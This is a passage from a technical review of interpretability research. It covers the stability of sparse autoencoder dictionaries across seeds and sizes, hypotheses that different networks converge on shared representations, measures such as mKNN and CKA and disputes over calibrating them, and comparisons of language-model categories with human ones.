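SAEs offer another way to choose the axes. An SAE takes an activation vector x from a trained model. Each latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ and computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

which measures how far x extends along eᵢ, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Each latent also has an output direction dᵢ of length 1. The decoder multiplies each fᵢ by this direction and adds up the results:

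x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts the directions and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

which is the reconstruction error plus the price on activity described earlier. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, has no such price and instead keeps only the k largest values of fᵢ. Researchers call the full set of output directions the dictionary.

A sparsity penalty can distinguish the canary–salmon axis from its rotations. If we subtract the first two modes from the canary's properties, the remainder has length 0.71 and lies exactly on the canary–salmon axis. The original pair of axes describes it with one nonzero number, 0.71. The rotated pair needs two numbers of 0.5, for a total activity of 1. The same holds for the other three items, so a penalty on total activity is lower for the original pair. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes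 the general case. Without the penalty, we could mix the latents freely and undo the mixing in the decoder. With it, the only harmless changes are reordering the latents and flipping their signs.

However, this doesn't guarantee a sensible list. Suppose we train an SAE directly on the properties of the four items, without the constants, and λ is so small that it only decides between codes with the same error. The best dictionary then depends on how many latents we allow:

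| Latents | Best dictionary | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Animals, plants | 2 |
| 3 | Animals, oak, rose; or plants, canary, salmon | 1 |
| 4 | Canary, salmon, oak, rose | 0 |

With four latents, no latent represents the category of animals. The canary has three properties, so a latent of its own represents it with an activity of √3 = 1.73. Using one latent for "grows and moves" and another for "flies" would need a total activity of 1.41 + 1 = 2.41. With three latents, sparsity rules out any group that contains both the canary and the oak, but it leaves two equally good dictionaries, and which one training finds depends on the random seed.

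*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that sparsity also can't separate features that always occur together. If every flying animal in the data also has feathers, one latent can represent both properties without increasing the training loss.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would list the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write that such a list should be unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that none of its units can be split into smaller ones.

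"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness with eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The test, called stitching, moves latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction error falls, the new latent carries information that the SAE lacked. If the error rises, the new latent duplicates information the SAE already had and should replace an old latent. Latents tended to reduce the error when their cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller SAE's dictionary was below 0.7.

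Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed activations much less accurately where this phrase occurred. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some features completely instead of merging them into broader ones. Reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size tested, so the experiment does not indicate how long a complete list would be.

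Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the output directions of another SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, a language model chose the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

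This is good evidence that the directions in a large dictionary share meaningful parts. It is weaker evidence that the parts are more basic than the directions they make up, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Much of what distinguishes Einstein's direction from the others may lie in the unexplained 45%, and the model could still use that direction as a single unit.

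Leask and colleagues also explain why large SAEs might learn combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and activate only one at a time, which is sparser. As with the latent for the canary, sparsity favours the specific case over the properties it shares with others. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

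### The same SAE with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs of the same size on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. Because latents have no natural order, an algorithm paired them one to one to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and output directions both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, an angle of about 45°. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close, though the threshold is loose for two supposedly identical concepts.

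Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia 160M and found that they shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, it was 30%. Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the others. A single SAE therefore misses many features that people could recognise, and training a few more doesn't complete the list.

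Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The smaller dictionary and the looser matching rule, which compared only output directions, may have contributed to the higher agreement.

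Stable and unstable latents also differed in their descriptions and effects. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring, or piece of a word, for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the effects of removing each kind, taking out four times as many unstable latents because they were active less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

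They then repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Explanations of its latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. So stability across seeds is better evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned than a high-scoring explanation is.

Recurrence between seeds isn't a reliable measure of importance, though. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) found that the 50 most important latents recurred in only 5–11% of comparisons between seeds, while the average for the whole dictionary was 47–63%. This held in five models whose activations are dominated by very large values along one direction. Each SAE divided that direction among a different set of latents. The direction is the first principal component of the activations, which doesn't depend on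 the SAE's seed.

Stability also depends on how many latents are active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time and 56% with 128, but almost none with 256. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend over smaller ranges, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. In the experiments on GPT-2, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%, even after the SAE had trained on 10 billion tokens.

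These results are all about SAE descriptions of a model. If Cammarata is right that individual neurons are the natural units, the model could have a definite list of concepts even though different SAEs produce different lists.

### Attempts to make the list repeatable

The older type of SAE, which penalizes latent activity during training, can produce more stable latents. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of the latents in one such SAE were stable and 0.3% were unstable. However, it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents explained 89%. Researchers disagree about whether the older type is always more stable, and one 2025 study found the opposite. The number of latents that never activate may explain part of the disagreement.

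In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which restrict the dictionary instead. A clustering algorithm first finds representative points in the data. Every output direction must then be a weighted average of these points, although one version allows a small correction. They reported that separate runs produced more similar dictionaries with this restriction.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) showed that this similarity came from the starting point. All the runs had begun with the same representative points as their dictionary, so their dictionaries were identical before training. When they gave each archetypal SAE a different random start, the runs did become more similar during training, but more slowly than ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35, compared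 with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs.

They also gave ordinary SAEs the same fixed start. On image data, the distance between two of these SAEs' dictionaries after matching was 0.07, compared with 0.24 for archetypal SAEs and 0.43 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. The pattern was the same on Pythia, with smaller differences. The tests covered one layer of one language model and images of a single class, rabbits, so the archetypal restriction might still help elsewhere. But agreement between runs is evidence about the data only if the runs could have disagreed, and a shared starting point makes them agree without making the list of concepts more correct.

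Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, an SAE could still have more than one way to describe the same point. Suppose three latents have output directions that lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°. A step of length 1 at 60° equals the sum of a step of length 1 at 0° and another at 120°. If the SAE can use two latents at once, it can describe that point with the middle latent alone or with the two outer ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore calls an SAE identifiable only if separate runs produce nearly the same dictionary and also activate nearly the same latents for each input. The paper proves that the first condition doesn't guarantee the second.

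They propose three changes to the TopK SAE. The first allows negative activations, so the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions. The second adds a penalty that pushes latents likely to be active together towards right angles. The third uses an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another. Each number is the overlap between two runs, calculated as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either.

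| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia 160M | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 11% | 40% | 52% |
| With negative activations | 49% | 63% | 52% |
| With the angle penalty as well | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 99.7% | 38% | 36% |

The full version is almost perfectly repeatable on the synthetic data. On real activations, it is less repeatable than the standard SAE, though it reconstructs them more accurately. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of finding the best solution during training. Another possible reason is that a language model's activations don't come from a fixed list of concepts. The synthetic data was generated from a list of 4,096 concepts, so there was a correct list to find.

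As another remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the latents that had reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and performed comparably on a standard set of interpretability tests. This is the most convincing of the remedies on real activations, although it requires several training runs. It also selects for latents that one type of SAE learns repeatedly, which could include that type's systematic errors. During further training, some of the latents moved towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

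### What stays the same when the latents change

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs point in different directions but occupy much the same part of activation space. They used SVD to find the main directions among one run's unstable latents, and these directions also approximated the unstable latents in other runs well. This resembles the tie in the four-item example, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it.

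To test whether such a tie is enough to cause instability, they created artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the SAEs still recovered much of the plane's structure. This shows that crowding many features into a few dimensions can produce unstable latents, but not that crowding explains all the unstable latents in GPT-2. Those effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones, and a subspace that large rules out far fewer lists than a plane does.

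*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents recur when it is retrained with a new seed, but that clusters of latents with related meanings may be more consistent. For example, one SAE might have a latent for oaks where the other has one for trees, while both have latents related to plants.

Distances and angles between activations don't depend on an SAE, but they can also be ambiguous. Yao and colleagues give the example of attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on the others. It computes a query vector for one word and key vectors for the others, then takes their inner products. If we multiply one coordinate of every query by ten and divide the same coordinate of every key by ten, the inner products and the model's output stay the same, but two queries that were close together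 may end up far apart. A claim that queries form clusters could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. This rescaling doesn't affect the activations that pass from layer to layer, where researchers usually look for concepts.

Scale matters less for a claim about subspaces, because any invertible linear change of coordinates maps planes to planes and lines to lines. But we can know the plane without knowing which concepts the model uses within it. If a later layer responded to the difference between canaries and salmon but not to the difference between oaks and roses, that would be a reason to prefer the original axes to the rotated ones.

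Finding such a difference requires experiments on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends these experiments for matched latents too, and recommends reporting both how many pairs point in similar directions and how many have the same effect on the output. In DINOv2, the share of pairs with the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

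## Do different models arrive at the same categories?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents, but this may be due to the SAEs rather than the model. Networks with different designs and training data could still group things in much the same way. Three hypotheses predict that they do, for different reasons.

### Three hypotheses about convergence

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which says that different networks form similar features and similar circuits, the small groups of connected units that compute those features. They found detectors for simple things such as curves in image networks of several designs, and also in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. Curve detectors are also an easy case. Curves are useful for describing almost any photograph,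 so two networks could both detect them without both having a category for dogs.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their whole arrangements of points become more similar, even if one network learns from images and another from text, because both approach the same statistical model of reality. Their suggested mechanism resembles theories of word embeddings. If a network learns to distinguish pairs of items that occur together from pairs that don't, then under ideal conditions the inner product of two items' representations equals log(P_ij / P_iP_j) plus a constant. Two networks that observe the same world through different data would then learn the same inner products.

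*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out gaps in this argument. Co-occurrence may differ between datasets, and between images and text. In addition, a representation with a few thousand dimensions can reproduce a co-occurrence table for billions of items only if the table has a fairly simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does.

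In his Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, John Wentworth expects many kinds of minds, including people and neural networks, to end up using roughly the same summaries of the world. His argument is based on physical systems rather than on networks. He reasons that most details of a system make no difference far away or much later, so a short summary is enough to predict whatever can be predicted about those distant places and times.

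One of these hypotheses can hold without the others. Two networks might both have a curve detector but arrange everything else differently. They might also arrange everything the same way just because they were trained on the same websites, rather than because of any natural abstraction.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an exact definition of such a summary. They use "latent" in the statistician's sense, for a quantity that appears in a model of the world but that nobody observes directly, so a natural latent is not a unit of an SAE. Suppose that we observe two things, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

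- Mediation: given Λ, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂.

The unknown bias of a die mediates between two rolls, because once we know the bias, knowing one roll doesn't help us predict the other. But the bias isn't redundant, since we can't work it out from a single roll. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, but it may not mediate between them, because the patches can have other things in common, such as the lighting.

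Temperature meets both conditions. Once we know the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, the motion of the atoms in one chunk gives no further information about the atoms in another, well-separated chunk. Either chunk is also enough to find the temperature, since both have the same one. This redundancy is only approximate, and the error shrinks as the chunks get larger. In a simple gas, a temperature calculated from the speeds of N atoms has a typical relative error of √(2/(3N)), which is 82% for one atom, 0.8% for 10,000 atoms and less than a billionth for 10¹⁸.

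A forum post with the same main title, *Natural Latents*, applies the conditions to an isolated gas at two moments. Energy is conserved, so we can calculate it from the state at either moment. Chaotic motion scrambles everything else, so the energy is the only information the two states share.

The main theorem concerns two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, as long as Bob's also mediates. This is because Bob's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including anything we could learn equally well from X₁ alone or X₂ alone. For example, if Bob explains the gas by tracking every atom in the left-hand chunk, Alice can still calculate the temperature from his description.

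The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each mediates trivially. Alice's variable must be redundant to be a function of each, so only natural latents have this guarantee.

The theorem guarantees that translation is possible, but not that Alice and Bob use the same categories. Bob's description contains the temperature, but Bob may never use it. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same parts, and some choices of parts have no natural latent.

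Everyday categories are harder to account for than temperature. A commenter on the *Natural Latents* post points out that a single atom of a dog could also belong to a cat or an elephant, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. The reply accepts that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. It suggests that we should be able to recognise the dog from most random samples of, say, 2% of its atoms, but the simple ways of making this precise don't work. Another commenter notes that arbitrary things can be natural latents. If Bob copies some green lines from Alice's painting, the lines are a natural latent of the two paintings.

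### How to compare two networks

Researchers can't compare real networks unit by unit, because the fifth unit of one doesn't correspond to the fifth unit of another. Instead, they give both networks the same m inputs and compare how each network arranges them. If one network takes images and the other takes text, they give photographs to the first and the matching captions to the second.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) compares neighbours. For each input i, N_A(i) is the set of its k nearest neighbours in network A, and N_B(i) is the same for network B. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

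mKNN = (1/mk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the inner products. For each network, we subtract the average point and put the inner products of all pairs of inputs into a table K. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² × Σ K_B²).

It equals 1 if the arrangements are identical except for a shift, a rotation or a change of overall scale.

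The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that two networks each place six items on a line:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with k = 1, mKNN is 1. But CKA is only 0.25, because network A places the plants between the animals and the vehicles, while network B places the animals in the middle. If we shuffled the items of one network at random, both measures would average 0.2, so the neighbours match perfectly but the overall layout matches hardly better than chance. With larger groups, CKA could stay high while mKNN dropped, if network B kept the groups where they are in A but shuffled the members within each group.

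### Calibrating against chance

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The overlap between the models' nearest neighbours, measured by mKNN with k = 10, rose with the performance of the language model. Bangachev and colleagues note that Huh's team saw only "a very weak trend" with CKA, so the original evidence was mainly about neighbours.

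*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) found that model width and depth can each raise similarity scores without any real convergence. For unrelated random data, CKA grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, and some of the models had eight times as many dimensions as inputs. Width doesn't affect the chance level of mKNN, which is k/(m − 1), or about 1% here. Deeper models get more chances of a lucky match, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score.

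Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each belonged to the wrong image, and repeating the whole search for the best match. After many shuffles, they set a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If s is the real score, the calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or 0 if s is below c. A perfect match still scores 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each combining one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one arrangement can be rotated onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby points showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the models agree on which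 points are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.45 does not rule out global convergence, and they describe their result as little evidence for it rather than evidence against it.

### Why neighbours might agree when distances don't

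Bangachev and colleagues offered an explanation in May. They assume that each object has a few attributes from a long list, and that every model represents the object as a sum of directions, one for each attribute. The attributes are the same for all models, but each model has its own directions and weights for them. Training on limited data adds noise.

The four-item example shows why this could preserve neighbours. With every attribute weighted 1, the canary's inner product was 2 with the salmon (both grow and move) and 1 with the oak (both grow). If a model instead weights "grows" at 2 and "moves" and "has roots" at 0.5, the inner products become 4.25 and 4. The salmon is still closer to the canary, but the gap between animals and plants has almost disappeared.

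To test the idea, they took 30 representations from vision, language and combined models and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each. They then measured how well pairs of models agreed on which inputs were neighbours, using both the SAEs' sparse codes and the original representations. The sparse codes usually agreed more, especially between models trained on different kinds of data, and the exceptions were mostly pairs that handled the same kind. They also matched latents across models and found far stronger correlations than after shuffling the inputs.

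This fits the explanation, but part of the gain may have a simpler cause. Subtracting the average point from each representation and rescaling also increased agreement for every pair of models, without any SAE. SAEs have their own problems too, such as the differences between seeds.

The evidence about noise is more straightforward. Bangachev and colleagues gave common English words to language models and text-embedding models and measured neighbour agreement in groups of 500 words, from the most frequent to the rarest. Agreement fell as words became rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. Statistical errors normally shrink this way as the sample grows, so a word four times rarer should have about twice the error. The pattern persisted when the analysis was limited to words that every model treats as a single token, or to only nouns, verbs or adjectives.

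### Relations and distances

mKNN and CKA differ in both scale and exactness. mKNN compares only close neighbours and ignores their exact distances, while CKA compares all pairs and uses their exact distances. In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, using a measure that covers the whole space but ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. A tree for m points has m − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that both networks have. In the six-item example, the two trees share three of their five links (canary to salmon, oak to rose and car to truck), so the score is 0.6.

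They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration as Gröger and colleagues. Tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as mKNN did. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale. A smaller τ demands closer agreement.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Share of mKNN that remained | Share of tree overlap that remained |
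|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were bound to fall, since stricter weights can only lower them. The rise with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. You and colleagues concluded from this that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

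### A dispute about the correction itself

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenged both of these results in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They object to the tree measure because a spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap partly repeats mKNN with k = 1. In the six-item example, all three shared links join nearest neighbours, and the two networks share none of the links between groups, which carry the global information. In real vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The other links agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size. Trees therefore provide fairly weak evidence for global convergence.

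Their objection to the calibration is more technical. After random shuffling, the average CKA is

√(D_A D_B) / (m − 1),

where D is a layer's effective number of dimensions, which is high if the points spread out equally in many directions. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 10 have a chance level of 0.01, and two with 300 have a chance level of 0.29. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the threshold ends up close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if the best match came from a different pair. A large model can thus lose points for one high-dimensional layer that had nothing to do with its score.

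For example, suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the order reverses. Shi and colleagues found this kind of change in three of the four language-model families they tested. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
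|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, so the trend remained after calibration. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead, either the middle or the last, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any model family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

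This seems right, but their own results show how fragile all these trends are. They expected the trend in LLaMA-1 to persist if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best match, but it reversed to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to rule out chance. A minor preprocessing choice can also reverse the trends, even the growth of mKNN, which the earlier papers agreed on. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

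The agreement is also small. With 256 captioned photographs and k = 10, the median overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.091, or less than one shared neighbour in ten. With 16,384 photographs, it was 0.0085. The chance level fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose relative to chance, from about 2 times to about 14 times. For two copies of Pythia trained from different seeds, the overlap hardly changed as the set grew.

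Koepke and colleagues saw a similar drop in an earlier 2026 study and concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the test. The ten nearest neighbours among 16,384 photographs are much closer than the ten nearest among 256, so the comparison becomes finer as the set grows. When the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the number of photographs, the overlap stays nearly stable. The two accounts seem compatible, since models that agree less on finer comparisons share mainly coarse structure.

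Real vision and language models differ in which pairs they place closer together, as well as in the distances themselves. Allowing for any stretching that preserves the order of distances explained only about 0.1% more of the difference in distances than a straight-line fit did. Shi and colleagues prove that distances can differ while their order stays the same in a simplified setting, where two networks learn the same relations with different training objectives. If D is a squared distance in one network, it becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant, which shrinks large distances.

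### Shared world or shared data

If the networks in these comparisons do converge to some extent, one possible reason is that they learned mostly from things people made. People choose what to photograph and from how far away, using cameras built for the light human eyes can see. They also write the captions and articles, using categories that suit their needs. A vision model and a language model may therefore agree about dogs because people both photograph dogs and write about them as one kind of thing. The networks also share learning biases, such as a preference for simple, smooth functions.

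On this account, models do converge, but on the world as people record it. Networks trained only on simulations of quantum particles or folding proteins might converge on categories that have no counterpart in photographs. Combining every existing dataset wouldn't remove the dependence on human choices, because satellites and microscopes also record what people decided to measure. The finding about word frequency is consistent with this view, since people's habits determine which words appear often enough for models to represent them similarly.

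There is some evidence that design matters too. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how a simulated scene changes after an action. Each network received its input from a different image model, which stayed fixed during training. The networks with transformer input generally came to share more neighbours as they trained, but the one with input from ResNet, an older convolutional design, did not converge with them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the design of the image models. However, the ResNet version also performed worst in four of the five environments, so it may not have learned enough to converge.

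The strongest reply to the objection uses the gas example, because it gives a reason for agreement that doesn't depend on shared training data. In *The Plan*, a 2025 update on this research, Wentworth argues that energy, particle count and volume summarise everything useful for predicting a gas after a short time. He argues that this is a property of the gas, so it holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Critics respond that even in physics, someone has to choose which quantities to track and how coarsely. The theorem partly answers them, since a reasoner who tracks every atom in one chunk can still calculate the temperature.

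The reply works fairly well for gases, but nobody has shown that the conditions hold for dogs. The theorem also leaves open which observations and parts to use, so people have to choose them. Comparing models trained on photographs and text can't settle the question, because both sides expect those models to agree. Models trained on data from very different scales and instruments would be a better test.

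### From similar geometry to shared categories

Two models might have different categories even if the geometry of their representations matched perfectly. In the example with tied modes, rotating the axes left every distance between the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose unchanged, but one rotated axis grouped the canary with the oak. Two models with a CKA of 1 could therefore use different groupings in their later layers. Models could also agree on which items are neighbours but draw the boundaries between categories in different places, as the circle of months shows.

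Two models can also share categories when their geometry differs. In the six-item example, both networks have the same three groups, although CKA is close to chance. Low CKA is therefore weak evidence against models sorting things into the same kinds, and high mKNN is only indirect evidence for it. Comparing paired SAE latents comes closer to comparing categories. The latents of different models are correlated far above chance, but we can't tell from this how many have a real counterpart.

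Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a further problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse". A second network that responds in the same way doesn't help us choose, because it also responds to badly lit horses. Landau and Keren suggest examining what the rest of the system does with the state and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

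Li and colleagues used stitching, joining layers from one of their trained networks to later layers from another through a small trained adapter, and tested whether the combination could still plan actions. For several pairs of good models, it lost little performance. The first model's representation therefore contained the information that the second model's later layers needed, although the adapter may have helped convert it into a form they could use.

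## How closely do learned categories match human ones?

Even if all models converged on the same categories, people might divide things up differently. Psychologists study how people do this in several ways. They ask people whether something belongs to a category, such as whether a bat is a bird. They also measure typicality, which is how good an example of a category something is. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two, without being given any category names.

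*Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) describes prototype theory, one explanation of typicality. According to this theory, people represent a category by the average of its members. Most birds are small and can fly, so a robin is closer to the average than a penguin. The average depends on a person's experience, though, so someone who works in Antarctica might find penguins quite typical.

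The linear theory of Saxe and colleagues similarly defines an item's typicality as its weight in the mode that separates the category from others. The canary and the salmon have the same weight in the animal–plant mode, so they are equally typical animals. An animal with fewer of the shared properties would normally have a smaller weight. Such a network therefore learns typicality along with the category, and compression alone doesn't have to erase it.

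### Clusters and categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with the results of three classic 1970s studies of human categories. They digitised these results, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. They tested more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and two older word embeddings, word2vec and GloVe.

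To test category membership, they took each item's representation from the input layer, where a word has the same vector in every context. They also put the item into the sentence "This is a…" and recorded its representation in every later layer. They grouped the representations with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories, and compared the clusters with those categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI). AMI is 1 if the clusters match the categories exactly and about 0 if they match only as well as chance would produce.

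The average AMI was about 0.45 in the input layer and 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT, a Google model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models 100 times larger. BERT is an encoder, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. Most newer language models are decoders, which use only the preceding words. Encoders also did better in a smaller comparison of model families with matched training data, so differences in data don't seem to explain their advantage. Word2vec and GloVe scored almost as high as the best layers of modern models, which fits the earlier finding that word counts contain much of WordNet's hierarchy.

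Larger models were no better in English, but they were better when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Shani and colleagues suggest that small models had seen too little text in those languages.

These scores are clearly above chance, but human categories helped to produce them by determining the number of clusters and which layer counted as best. Psychologists had also chosen the items as examples of familiar categories. The average of 0.45 for the input layer is doubtful, because the paper's detailed results contain no input-layer score above 0.29 for any language model, and those for Llama 3.1 70B are all below 0.05.

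### Typicality inside the model

Shani and colleagues then tested whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For each item, they calculated the cosine between its representation and that of the category name, then compared the resulting ranking of items with the ranking from human ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows some results for the input layer.

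| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

In the layers with the best clusters, the correlations were usually even weaker. For BERT, they fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models learn the boundaries of human categories but not their internal structure.

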